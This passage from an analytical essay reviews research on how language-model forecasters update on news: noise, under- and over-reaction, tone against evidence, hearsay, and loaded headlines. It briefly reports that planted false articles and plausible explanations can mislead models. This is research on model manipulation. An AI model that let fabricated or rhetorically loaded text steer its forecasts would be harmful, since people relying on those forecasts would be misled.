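A language model forecaster also has a noise floor, the amount its forecast changes when the same system runs again on the same input. An evaluator who doesn't measure it could easily mistake noise for overreaction to news. Suppose a system's repeated forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each daily update then adds about 0.005 of squared movement, because both the old and the new forecast contain random error. Over 30 days this adds about 0.15, so the total for a question that starts at 30% will be around 0.36 instead of 0.21, even if the system responds correctly to every article. Averaging ten independent runs each day would reduce the 30-day addition to about 0.015.

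Comparing movement with uncertainty reduction misses some failures. A calibrated forecaster who stays at 30% and ignores all news until the question resolves has an expected movement of 0.21, which equals the initial uncertainty. The comparison also misses errors in updates from 50%, because any change from there adds as much movement as it removes uncertainty. This makes it less useful for models that hedge towards 50%.

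Opposite errors can also cancel out. A forecaster might underreact to the report in the earlier example, moving to only 40% or 25% when it should move to 60% or 15%. Its movement would then average 0.19, below the expected 0.21. But suppose that before the report comes out, it also reads a forceful article containing no information, rises from 30% to 40%, and then falls back. Each of those two moves adds 0.01, which brings the average to 0.21. This forecaster passes the movement test even though it overweights rhetoric and underweights evidence. To catch it, an evaluator has to know which text caused which move, for example by rewording the same fact or by comparing the model's response to a news story with the human crowd's.

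## Whether models move the right way and far enough on real news

Researchers have judged how models respond to real news by comparing the models' forecasts with those of a human crowd, with the eventual outcome, or with the forecast the same model makes from scratch.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from late December 2025 to late March 2026 to AI agents, one day at a time. The agents had to answer 330 questions about events after their training data ended. On each simulated day, an agent could search an archive of articles published up to that date, revise any of its forecasts, or move on to the next day. The questions had no fixed list of answers, so agents had to think of possible outcomes and give each a probability. This makes accuracy much lower than on yes-or-no questions.

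By the last day, the best agent, running OpenAI's GPT 5.5, had put its highest probability on the right answer for 24.8% of the questions. When the researchers stopped new articles from arriving, that fell to 17.9%, so the news improved its forecasts. But when they asked it each question separately, one day before the question was due to resolve and with no earlier forecast to revise, it got 31.2%. By that measure, following the news day by day gave the agent only about half of the improvement the same news made possible.

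Poor weighing of evidence is only one possible reason for the shortfall. During the replay, the agent had to manage hundreds of questions, and it couldn't update on an article it never searched for. In early runs, agents based on DeepSeek and Qwen entered forecasts on the first day and then advanced the calendar without updating them, until the researchers added instructions encouraging updates.

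Another experiment by Goel and colleagues is better evidence that agents stay too close to their starting numbers. They gave five agents the same first forecasts, taken from the weakest of the five. Scores ranged from −1 for full confidence in a wrong answer to 1 for full confidence in the right one, with 0 for making no forecast. After three months all five agents were still below zero, even though the stronger ones had earned positive scores when they started from their own forecasts. The agents were also told their negative scores as questions resolved.

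A few of the questions had matching markets on Polymarket. GPT 5.5's forecast of who would become prime minister of Nepal tracked the market with a slight lag, perhaps because its archive contained no social media posts. It was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl and well behind it on the Grammy awards. These cases show that a strong model can update sensibly on real news, but they are too few to show how often it does.

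### One headline against the crowd's shift

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) make the most direct claim that models under-react, in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* Their benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a piece of news. They used new comments from forecasters under each question as a sign that something relevant had happened, then searched for articles from the week before each comment and kept the one most similar to it.

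Each model forecast the question twice, in separate runs. In one run, the prompt gave the date the question opened and no news. In the other, it gave the date the article appeared and the article's title and headline. The model answered on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (almost certain), and the researchers compared the change in its answer with the shift in the crowd forecast between the same two dates.

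The researchers labelled every change as up, down or still. The six models matched the crowd's label between 22% and 35% of the time, while random guessing would match it 33% of the time. The models did better when the researchers asked them only which way the news should move the forecast. The best model then matched the crowd 49% of the time, compared with 34% when the researchers inferred the direction from its two probabilities. Some of that improvement may have come from the larger models often answering "still", which was right whenever the crowd hadn't moved.

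When the same model was given more news, with all the headlines collected since the question opened, its agreement with the crowd fell from 34% to 30% measured by probabilities, and from 49% to 44% measured by direction alone.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often move in the right direction but respond far too little. Their agreement figures only weakly support the claim about direction, and their measure of size can't show that models respond too little. It squares the gap between the model's shift and the crowd's, so a shift that is 15 points too large scores the same as one that is 15 points too small. Regressing the models' shifts on the crowd's would have distinguished overreaction from underreaction.

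The comparison also puts the crowd and the models on different scales. Before comparing them, the researchers convert the crowd's probability P into a confidence score:

crowd score = 1 / (1 + e^−(1 + log₂ P))

A crowd forecast of 50% counts as 0.50, but one of 90% counts as only 0.70. A rise from 50% to 90% is therefore 20 points for the crowd and about 40 for a model. This understates upward moves by the crowd, so it could hide some under-reaction by the models. The ten-step answer scale can also hide a model's correct moves. A model that correctly moves from 62% to 65% may answer 6 both times, and the researchers mark it wrong because they count even the smallest crowd movement as up or down.

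A more serious difficulty is that the crowd and the model responded to different information. The crowd's shift is measured from the day the question opened to the day the article appeared, which could be months, so it includes the effect of everything forecasters learned in between. A perfect forecaster who saw only the latest headline would often move less than the crowd did. The crowd's shift may also miss part of the article's own effect, since some forecasters would have read it a day or two later. Giving the models all the headlines partly answers this objection, but the forecasters could still read much more than headlines.

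The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and can run on a good laptop. In one test the researchers gave them the crowd's current forecast, and their agreement with the crowd still didn't improve, although they could have done well by repeating the number. GPT-4.5, by contrast, followed the market prices it was shown almost exactly. Training in step-by-step reasoning helped the small models, raising agreement from 26% to 35% for the one with 7 billion parameters. EvolveCast is therefore good evidence that small models make poor use of headlines, but it offers little evidence about how the best models of late 2026 respond to full articles.

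Other evidence of under-reaction doesn't rely on a crowd. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compared each model's updates with those its own probabilities implied, and every model updated too little. The shortfall was larger when the models gave the wording of the evidence a lower probability, but the researchers couldn't fully explain it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B played repeated games against an opponent whose behaviour it had to work out. Its updates were about the right size in early rounds but too small later, which resembles the way the *FutureSim* agents failed to move away from bad starting forecasts.

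*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models supplied with news sources gave less extreme probabilities than prediction markets, usually even when the market was almost certain of an outcome. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely than other models, while Claude Sonnet 4 tended not to give high probabilities. But this compares the levels of forecasts, not their changes, and a model that always hedges towards 50% can still respond properly to each new article. The comparison also covers only outcomes that happened, which makes confident forecasts look better than they would across all questions.

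### When news makes forecasts worse

Karkar and Chopra, whose tariff example appeared earlier, judged forecasts against the eventual outcomes. They chose 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, 25 in each of six categories, and gave them to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without news. The table shows the share of questions on which the models picked the correct outcome.

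| Category | Average of four models, without news | With news | GPT-5 alone, without news | With news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |

On average, news made the four models more accurate in finance and sports and less accurate in technology and entertainment. Across all six categories, average accuracy fell from 64% to 62%. GPT-5, the newest of the four, did at least as well with news as without it in every category, so the declines in technology and entertainment came entirely from the other three.

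These differences could easily be due to chance. With 25 questions in a category, each question accounts for 4 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error on one model's accuracy is roughly 20 points either way. Averaging four models doesn't reduce that margin much, because they answered the same questions and probably made many of the same mistakes. GPT-5's overall improvement was five questions out of 150.

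The paper also reports Brier scores, but at least some of them can't be right. Without news, GPT-4.1 picked the right side on 88% of the geopolitics questions and got a Brier score of 0.40. A forecast on the right side of 50% adds at most 0.25 to the total and one on the wrong side at most 1, so the worst possible average is:

0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34

One possible explanation is that the scoring treated some answers of "no, 90% confident" as a 90% chance of yes. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, but they don't measure how far a forecast moved. A rise from 12% to 42% leaves accuracy unchanged, even though a rise from 49% to 51% can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

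One error Karkar and Chopra saw in the models' reasoning was recency bias, which means giving too much weight to the latest headlines and too little to longer experience. In one of their examples, a model was asked on 11 June 2025 whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model put the chance at 34%. With news snippets that described the index as "flirting with 6000" and reported that strategists had raised their targets, it put the chance at 54%. The index did not finish above 6,050.

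The model's reasoning supports a different explanation. Without news, it had no current figure for the index, so it estimated the chance at several possible levels: about 10% if the index was at 5,800, 25% to 40% if it was between 5,900 and 5,980, and 50% to 65% if it had already reached 6,000. The snippets then showed that the index was near 6,000, and the model's new forecast of 54% fell within the range it had given for that case.

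That range was probably too high. From 6,000, the index needed to rise 0.8% in two trading days. If daily changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%, a fairly typical figure, the chance is about 28%. Before reading any news, the model had therefore overestimated how easily the index could rise, and the snippets led it to apply that mistake. The optimistic coverage may also have had some effect, since the model counted the strategists' upgrades as a reason for yes. But a system that ignored the tone of the coverage could have made the same forecast.

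The tariff question is similarly ambiguous. A third example, which the paper calls definition drift, is a clearer mistake. The question was whether "MATS applications" would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme and gave 58%. With news snippets that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, its forecast fell to 35%. Applications to the programme did open in March. News about the trucking show had a likelihood ratio of 1 for this question, so it shouldn't have moved the forecast at all. Weighing the reports more sceptically wouldn't have helped, because the model needed to notice that they were about something else.

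### Weak evidence and strong evidence

The same model can both under-react and over-react. Even in EvolveCast, one of the 7-billion-parameter models predicted a rise in 278 cases where the crowd hadn't moved, up from 221, when it was given more headlines. Research on people suggests how the two errors could be connected.

In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and too little to its weight, meaning how much of it there is or how reliable it is. (Good's "weight of evidence" takes account of both.) Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which. People tend to be more confident that it favours heads after three heads in three tosses than after ten heads in 17. The two results are equally good evidence, because each has three more heads than tails, which gives a likelihood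 ratio of (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4.

Augenblick and colleagues found, in an experiment and in market data, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. They suggest that people usually know which way to update but not how far. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* gives a similar explanation, in which people have a sense from experience of how much a piece of information usually matters and adjust it only partly for the case in front of them.

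To see how this would affect forecasts based on news, suppose a forecaster thinks a typical article deserves a likelihood ratio of 3 and, for each article, uses the value halfway between 3 and the true ratio on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster is again estimating whether a government will ban exports of a mineral, and starts at 10%.

| Article | True ratio | Ratio used | Correct forecast | Forecast made |
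|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful opinion piece with no new information | 1 | 1.7 | 10% | 16% |
| Vague hint from an official | 1.2 | 1.9 | 12% | 17% |
| Certain report of a signed decree | 20 | 7.7 | 69% | 46% |

A study of this forecaster will find over-reaction or under-reaction depending on which articles it uses. The opinion piece moves the forecast more than the official's hint should have, only because it looks like the kind of text that usually matters. If language models work this way, asking them to be more cautious about news would improve their response to the opinion piece but worsen their response to the decree.

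*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) gives this idea some support. Qwen3-32B saw the values of a random series one at a time and forecast the next. In some series, unusually high values soon faded, so they were little help in predicting what came next. In others, called random walks, the latest value was the best guide to the next one. When the model revised a forecast upward, the new forecast tended to be too high, which is a sign of over-reaction. People show the same pattern in this task. The effect was strongest where each new value carried the least information and weakest for random walks. This may be partly because the correct response to a random walk is to move the forecast all the way to the new value, which leaves less room for over-reaction. The study also used numbers rather than news, and its model was well behind the best of 2026.

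*FutureSim* similarly reports that when searches of real news turned up only weak or old evidence, agents that could keep notes often stayed with a reasonable earlier forecast. Agents without notes tended to reason from scratch and move too far towards a plausible but poorly supported answer. Goel and colleagues base this on reading the agents' reasoning, and they give no count of how often it happened. Agents with notes also sometimes treated their own earlier explanations as established facts and became overconfident.

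Other experiments fit the human pattern less well. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), models compared options, such as two investments, that had the same ratio of good to bad reports but different numbers of reports. Most models preferred the option with more good reports. The researchers conclude that the models mistake the amount of evidence for its strength. In Griffin and Tversky's account, people make nearly the opposite mistake and pay too little attention to the amount of evidence.

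It isn't clear that the models were wrong, though. Suppose one investment has eight good reports and four bad ones, and another has four good and two bad. Someone who began by thinking any proportion of good reports equally likely should estimate the first investment's true proportion at 9/14, or 64%, and the second's at 5/8, or 63%. If forced to choose, this person should pick the first every time. It would be a mistake to think the first much better, or to count reports copied from one another as separate evidence.

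How far a model revises its estimate can depend on the direction of the evidence as well as its strength. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (2026), models estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator and revised it as new evidence came in. They made bigger revisions for stronger evidence, as they should, but signs that the patient was getting worse moved them more than matching signs of improvement. A risk of 20% has more room to rise than to fall, so the researchers also measured each revision as a share of the room available. With strong evidence, bad news still had the larger effect in 67% of cases and good news in 27%. The models may have been cautious about sick patients in particular, so the result may not carry over to elections or tariffs.

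How a forecast is set up may affect how far a model moves its estimate at least as much as the strength of the evidence does. Under-reaction shows most clearly in models that followed something over a long period, as in the repeated games and the three-month replay, and over-reaction in models that had just received new material. The models in Akke and colleagues' chemistry experiments moved furthest after the first results. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), adding a false article to the texts a model read changed 88% of the forecasts that had opposed it on questions about price levels. A forecasting agent could easily make both mistakes, leaving a question alone for weeks and then moving too far on whatever article it finds.

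To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to give a current model weak and strong articles of known evidential value, both with and without its own earlier forecast. If the strength of the evidence is the cause, the model should overrate the weak articles and underrate the strong ones in both conditions. If the earlier forecast is the cause, the model should respond less to every article when it sees that forecast.

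## The same fact in plainer or more forceful words

News reports usually describe important events in dramatic language, so a forecaster that reads them tends to see strong evidence and forceful wording together. When its forecast then changes, nobody can tell which of the two caused the change. An experimenter can separate their effects by writing four versions of an article, one for each combination of weak or strong evidence with plain or forceful words.

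Take the question about mineral exports again, this time with a prior of 30%. In the weak articles, an official hints that the ministry may review its export rules. In the strong articles, the president signs a decree imposing the ban. Each article also has a forceful version, which gives the same facts but calls the news "stunning" and "explosive". The model sees one version at a time and forecasts from scratch, so one version can't affect its response to another. Suppose its average forecasts are as follows (the numbers are invented).

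| | Plain wording | Forceful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 34% | 45% |
| Strong evidence | 55% | 62% |

In log-odds, these forecasts are −0.66 and −0.20 for the weak evidence, and 0.20 and 0.49 for the strong evidence. The evidence effect is the average increase in log-odds from replacing weak evidence with strong evidence, and the wording effect is the average increase from replacing plain words with forceful ones.

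Evidence effect: (0.86 in plain words + 0.69 in forceful words) / 2 ≈ 0.78

Wording effect: (0.46 with weak evidence + 0.29 with strong evidence) / 2 ≈ 0.38

Replacing the hint with the decree multiplies the model's odds of a ban by about 2.2, and replacing plain words with forceful ones multiplies them by about 1.5. Rhetoric has a likelihood ratio of 1 by definition, but this model treats it as evidence with a ratio of about 1.5.

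### Reading the ratio

Dividing the wording effect by the evidence effect gives 0.48, so forceful language moves this model's estimate about half as much as replacing a hint with a signed decree. The ratio would be 0 for a model that ignored wording and 1 for a model that responded equally to wording and evidence.

The ratio also depends on which articles the experimenter picked. If the weak article had contained evidence against a ban, the evidence effect would have been larger and the ratio smaller, even if wording swayed the model just as much. Researchers can therefore use the ratio to rank models that read the same articles, but they can't compare ratios between studies that used different articles.

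A low ratio doesn't mean that a model weighs evidence correctly, either. Suppose the correct likelihood ratio is 1.2 for the hint and 6.4 for the report of the decree, as in the earlier examples. The correct forecasts are then 34% and 73%, whatever the wording. This model gets the plain hint right, overreacts to the forceful hint, and underreacts to both versions of the decree report. Forceful wording improves its forecast about the decree, moving it from 55% to 62%. If strong news usually comes in strong language, a model like this could get a respectable Brier score partly because it responds to tone.

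Forceful words added 11 points to the hint but only 7 to the decree, a difference the average obscures. This is what one would expect if the model relies on tone when an article gives it little other information.

The experiment also needs a neutral control article. Suppose an article on the history of mining in the country, which favours neither outcome, moves the forecast from 30% to 33%. Then three of the four percentage points that the plain hint added could come from reading any text on the subject. The control does not change the evidence and wording effects, because those compare one article with another.

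The experimenter also needs repeated runs to measure how much forecasts vary when the input stays the same. *One Fabrication Is Enough* tested how often a false article reversed a stock forecast that disagreed with it. When the system ran again without the article, 17% of those forecasts reversed anyway. In the invented example, if single forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, one run of each version gives the wording effect a standard error of about 0.21, more than half the size of the effect. Ten runs of each version reduce this to about 0.07. Repeated runs only make the result for one question more precise, so the experimenter still needs many questions to learn how the model usually behaves.

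### Changing the words and nothing else

It is hard to make an article more forceful without changing its facts. "Traders are reeling" adds a claim about traders. Replacing "may" with "will" changes the claim, and the study of merger rumours found that hedges like "may" help predict whether a rumour comes true.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) controls tone by randomly making explanations hedged, neutral or confident, whether or not they contain errors, and checks that the edits don't also change things like length. Tone therefore gives no clue to the errors. In news, though, changing "might" to "definitely" would still change what is reported.

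*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) defines a stronger style as one that broadens a text's implications, and a weaker style as one that limits them and stresses uncertainty. This definition has a similar problem, because a forceful article written to it would claim more than the plain one. The framework's pairwise comparisons would still be a good way to check that readers find the forceful article more forceful.

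Those readers should probably be people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to predict how 391 British participants would rank online comments by how convincing they were, and all six failed. Being forceful is different from being convincing, but the result is a reason not to use a model's impression of a text in place of a human reader's.

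Any rewording might move a forecast a little, even from one plain version to another. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), a study of how models learn from coin tosses, measured this noise by introducing the same record of heads and tails in four equally plain ways and comparing the results. A news experiment could do the same with several plain paraphrases of each article, and count only the movement beyond what the paraphrases produce.

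Some response to tone may still be justified, since confident wording is sometimes informative in ordinary news. The experimenter could remove this justification by telling the model that an editor chose the style by tossing a coin. The wording should then not change the model's estimate at all.

### Earnings against tone

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to run this full design on forecasting questions. The closest is *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (Khaybullina, 2026). Khaybullina wrote fictional earnings announcements and asked six small models whether the company's share price would rise or fall relative to the market the next day. She independently varied whether the shares had recently risen or fallen, whether the earnings beat or missed analysts' expectations, and whether the accompanying commentary was cheerful or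 gloomy. One pair of comments was "I feel optimistic about this announcement" and "I feel pessimistic about this announcement."

The company's actual earnings stayed the same within each set of announcements, and only the stated expectation changed. The prompt described the commentary as opinion with no additional facts. Khaybullina measured how far each reversal shifted the model's preference for the positive answer, in percentage points. In a separate test, she asked the models directly whether the earnings had beaten expectations.

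| Model | Effect of tone | Effect of earnings | Correct on whether earnings beat expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.02 | −0.15 | 55.2% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.22 | −0.10 | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.39 | −0.19 | 63.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6.46 | −0.08 | 51.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 45.01 | 6.57 | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.84 | 86.80 | 95.8% |

Tone had a larger effect than earnings in five of the six models. But the four smallest models did hardly better than guessing, which would be right half the time, at telling whether earnings had beaten expectations, so earnings could have little influence on them. Phi-3.5-mini is better evidence that tone can sway a model, because it usually recognised the earnings surprise and still gave tone almost seven times as much influence. Qwen2.5-7B gave earnings more influence than tone. Using the log-odds Khaybullina reports for the two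 possible answers, the ratio of the tone effect to the earnings effect is about 5.9 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Even the effect on Qwen2.5-7B is probably more than noise. An irrelevant detail about the colour of an office moved its score by 5.7 points on average, up or down, compared with 10.9 for tone. But nearly all the responses to tone went in the direction of the tone, whereas random reactions to new text would mostly cancel out. It's less clear that every such response was an error, because share prices depend partly on how investors feel, and a comment with no facts about the company may still be evidence of how the market will react.

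The experiment mainly varies the direction of the evidence, but answering the title question also requires varying its strength. It includes small and large earnings surprises, of 2% and 15%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of earnings was 79.5 points with the small surprises and 94.1 with the large ones, so the small surprises had most of the influence of the large ones. That resembles the pattern in which forecasters move in the right direction but by the wrong amount. But the small and large surprises belonged to different invented companies, and the score can't exceed 100, which left little room for a larger effect. The scores also come from a forced choice between two letters, so they aren't the probabilities a forecaster would state. And because the companies don't exist, there are no outcomes to show how much influence the earnings should have had.

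*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of what is missing on the evidence side. The researchers gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. The models then saw up to 16 experimental results, ranging from closely related to irrelevant, one at a time, and gave a probability after each. The researchers knew from a withheld experiment whether each hypothesis was supported.

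Igoe and colleagues can judge the size of an update without estimating a likelihood ratio. They measure each update in decibans and group updates of similar size. Among hypotheses that a model started at the same probability, those it has just raised by 5 decibans should have about 3.2 times the odds of being true as those it left almost unchanged. If the actual ratio is smaller, the model is overreacting. They tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both much stronger than Khaybullina's models, along with an open model. They found that models tended to overreact, though training an open model on its Brier score brought its updates closest to the right size.

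All the experimental results came in a standard format, so that study can't measure how the model responds to tone. The same method would work on news if researchers had enough resolved questions. They could check whether updates of the same size were related to the outcomes in the same way after plain articles as after forceful ones.

### Fact or hearsay

News often reaches a forecaster as something someone said. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested how much this matters in 15 configurations, each a combination of model, settings and access method. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

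Each item paired a photograph's caption with a statement about the scene. The model estimated the probability that the statement was true, and did so again in a separate call with one sentence added. A person had written that sentence to make the statement either more or less likely. The prompt introduced it with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

When the prompt presented the sentence as fact, it moved estimates in the labelled direction by an average of 16 to 29 points, depending on the configuration. Adding "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points, or about 11% to 37%, in 13 of the 15 configurations. For gpt-oss-120b, the reduction was 0.9 points and could have been chance. For Qwen3.5-4B, the measured movement was slightly larger with the hearsay wording.

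"Someone said that" is more than rhetoric. A forecaster should discount a claim introduced this way somewhat, because it may be false. How much depends on how plausible the claim already was and how trustworthy the speaker is.

Suppose a model gives a statement a 50% chance and would raise that to 80% if it learned some further fact for certain. It initially gives the fact a 20% chance of being true. If a trustworthy person's word raises that to 90%, the forecast for the statement should rise to 76%, which discounts the full 30-point increase by one eighth. If the source is right only 66% of the time, as the earlier rule of thumb assumed for unknown sources, the fact's probability rises to just 33% and the forecast should rise to 55%, a discount of 84%.

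The discounts Jhang measured would be far too small for the unreliable source and about right, or even too large, for the trustworthy one. The experiment can't show which applies. The prompts give no information about the speaker, and the people who wrote the extra sentences labelled only their direction, so there is no correct size to compare the discounts with. Jhang does not claim that the models moved too much or too little.

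Hearsay also produced more moves in the wrong direction. The rate rose in all seven configurations for which Jhang reports it, from 16% to 22% for OLMo-2 and from 5% to 8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort. Trusting a source less would shrink the movement without reversing it. The reversals may occur because "someone said" often suggests in conversation that the speaker doesn't quite believe the claim.

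In one case, the caption described two college football players, and the extra sentence claimed that both were ten years old. Gemma 4 26B's estimate for the statement went from 80% to 0% when the claim was presented as fact, and from 80% to 100% when it was presented as hearsay. It was reasonable to reject the claim, since ten-year-olds don't play college football. But rejecting it should have left the estimate near 80%, because an implausible rumour isn't usually strong evidence that the opposite is true.

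Some of the wrong-way moves are not clearly mistakes. In one example, a caption described someone playing a blue guitar, and the statement was that they were practising briefly before a concert. The writer thought the words "on a stage" made this more likely, but Qwen3.5-4B cut its estimate from 95% to 10%, apparently because someone on a stage may already be giving the concert. Random variation also contributes. When Jhang asked the two locally run models the same question twice, their answers differed by an average of 8 to 10 points, versus 2 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

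The study varies only the direction of the evidence and whether the article presents it as fact or hearsay. It has no neutral control article and no outcomes, and neither wording is very forceful. It does show that recent models respond to one signal of reliability, generally in a sensible direction. It does not test whether they respond differently to a named source or to several people saying the same thing.

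Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared many more wordings. They replaced each of 3,462 facts with a falsehood, such as "London is the capital of France", and expressed each falsehood in 19 ways. They then asked 18 models yes-or-no questions to see whether they accepted the falsehood. They counted only facts that a model already knew, and excluded two models that knew too few.

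Across the remaining 16 models, the most persuasive forms included claims phrased as if to a child, commands ("Remember that..."), formal language, appeals to authority and emotional appeals. The least persuasive included claims with "might" and reports of someone else's belief, such as "My brother believes...". The models therefore gave less weight to claims expressed with doubt, as they usually should. They showed little sign of giving extra weight to plain certainty, since claims containing words like "definitely" did not rank significantly above average.

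Some of the persuasive forms may have worked because they resemble instructions. A model that reads "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then says that London is the capital may just be following the instruction to suppose it. Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer falsehoods, but larger Qwen models trained to follow instructions accepted about as many as smaller ones. The largest models had around 30 billion parameters. The experiment also tests facts the models already know, whereas a forecaster reading a report of something that happened yesterday has no known fact to check it against. Yes-or-no answers also can't show how far a probability moved.

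### Headlines and war reporting

Forecasting systems often receive only a headline or a snippet, where a few loaded words make up much of the text. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented. They asked four Chinese models to rate the severity of each event on a five-point scale, repeating every request five times. Compared with an objective headline, an emotional one raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive one lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52 points.

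When the models also received the body of the article, the effect of the emotional headline fell by 54% to 80% but remained in every model. This is fairly direct evidence that tone matters more when a model has less information, as in the invented table. The same models rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the objective ones, so they could apparently recognise a loaded headline and still treat the event as more serious after reading it.

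The emotional headlines also replaced exact numbers with approximate ones, which may explain some of the effect. Severity ratings differ from forecasts, too, because someone can think an event is more serious without thinking that it makes an export ban or a ceasefire more likely.

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, measured the effect of news in probability units. They used 111 Polymarket questions about the war in Ukraine, 65 of which asked whether one side would control a certain town or area by a certain date. Three models forecast the market price up to a week ahead, once with only basic market information and once with English-language news, a war map, a price chart and traders' comments.

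On the territorial questions, the models' initial forecasts of Russian capture averaged 2.0 points above the market price. The extra material widened the gap to 3.4 points. The market was already about 3.5 points too high compared with what happened, so the models moved further from the truth. The increase was clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, at 2.4 and 1.4 points, but could have been chance for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

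Khandoga and colleagues put most weight on another figure. When the English material pushed a forecast towards capture, the push was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. They compare this with 50% and conclude that the coverage is systematically biased. But 50% is the wrong comparison for questions with a deadline, because the correct forecast usually falls as time runs out, as in the earlier ten-week example. Only three of the 65 territorial questions resolved yes, so upward pushes would be wrong more often than not even if the news were balanced.

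As a control, they also tested a model whose training data covered the period in question, and its upward pushes were wrong 72% of the time. They take this as a sign that the error comes from the text rather than from a lack of information about what happened, but the deadline would produce a similar result here too. The rise in average forecasts is better evidence, though it is small.

Some signs suggest that wording contributed to the bias. In the models' written reasoning, Russia was the subject of 2.3 to 3.7 times as many offensive verbs as Ukraine. The reasoning covered what would follow "if Russia succeeds" 60 times, but never what would follow "if Ukraine succeeds". Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias in all three models. But those sources differed in facts as well as wording, and coverage of a Russian offensive will naturally describe many Russian attacks. An experiment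 on wording would have to rewrite the same battlefield report in each side's terms.

### Tone or plausible content

If models are swayed mainly by tone, lurid writing is the greatest risk to their forecasts. But they may be swayed mainly by content that sounds plausible and fits the question, in which case a calm article could mislead them just as much.

The best evidence for the second view comes from Cai, Wang and colleagues' *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026). They showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Some answers came with an explanation by GPT-5.4 mini: a plain justification, a step-by-step account, or an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

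When given no explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% when given a plain justification and 29.9% when given a persuasive argument. Three models, including GPT-5.4 mini itself, rated how rhetorical the explanations were, and across the 41 techniques these ratings had zero correlation with how much the explanations misled the judges. Explanations built around threats were rated the most rhetorical and those packed with information the least, yet they reduced correct rejections by similar amounts, 15.2 and 14.4 points.

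The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The techniques' average ratings ran only from about 1.8 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and the judges disagreed about which techniques worked, so averaging across judges could hide real effects on individual models. The near-identical results for plain and persuasive explanations are more convincing. An explanation had to support the particular answer to make the judges more likely to accept it. Generic text that only looked like an explanation made them slightly more likely to reject the answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much more likely to reject it.

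Supportive explanations made the judges accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, and on average the judges got no clearly better at telling the two apart. The writer could make a plausible case for either kind of answer, so a plausible case was little or no evidence that an answer was correct. Even the plain justifications were therefore mostly rhetoric under the likelihood-ratio definition.

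But two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation than when they didn't. These judges could also check what they read against the image, whereas a model that reads a report of a secret meeting usually has nothing to check it against.

Earlier work on text supports the same conclusion. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) examined which paragraphs persuaded models when they had to choose between conflicting ones. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference, while similarity to the question strongly predicted the choices of every model except GPT-4. But readability and vocabulary don't capture urgency or confidence, and the models are now very old.

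Emotional wording clearly affected models that read only a headline and models too small to make good use of the numbers. It had much less influence when Zhou and Zhang added the article, and in Khaybullina's experiment the one model that read the earnings reliably gave them far more weight than the commentary. These results suggest that a capable model reading a full article responds mainly to its content and less to its tone. That conclusion rests on severity ratings, image questions and invented companies, so it could well be wrong about forecasts.

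The two explanations call for different precautions in a forecasting system. Rewriting every article in neutral language before the model reads it would remove much of the effect of tone, but it would not protect against a false report that was already calm, specific and relevant.

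## Who reports it, and how often it is repeated

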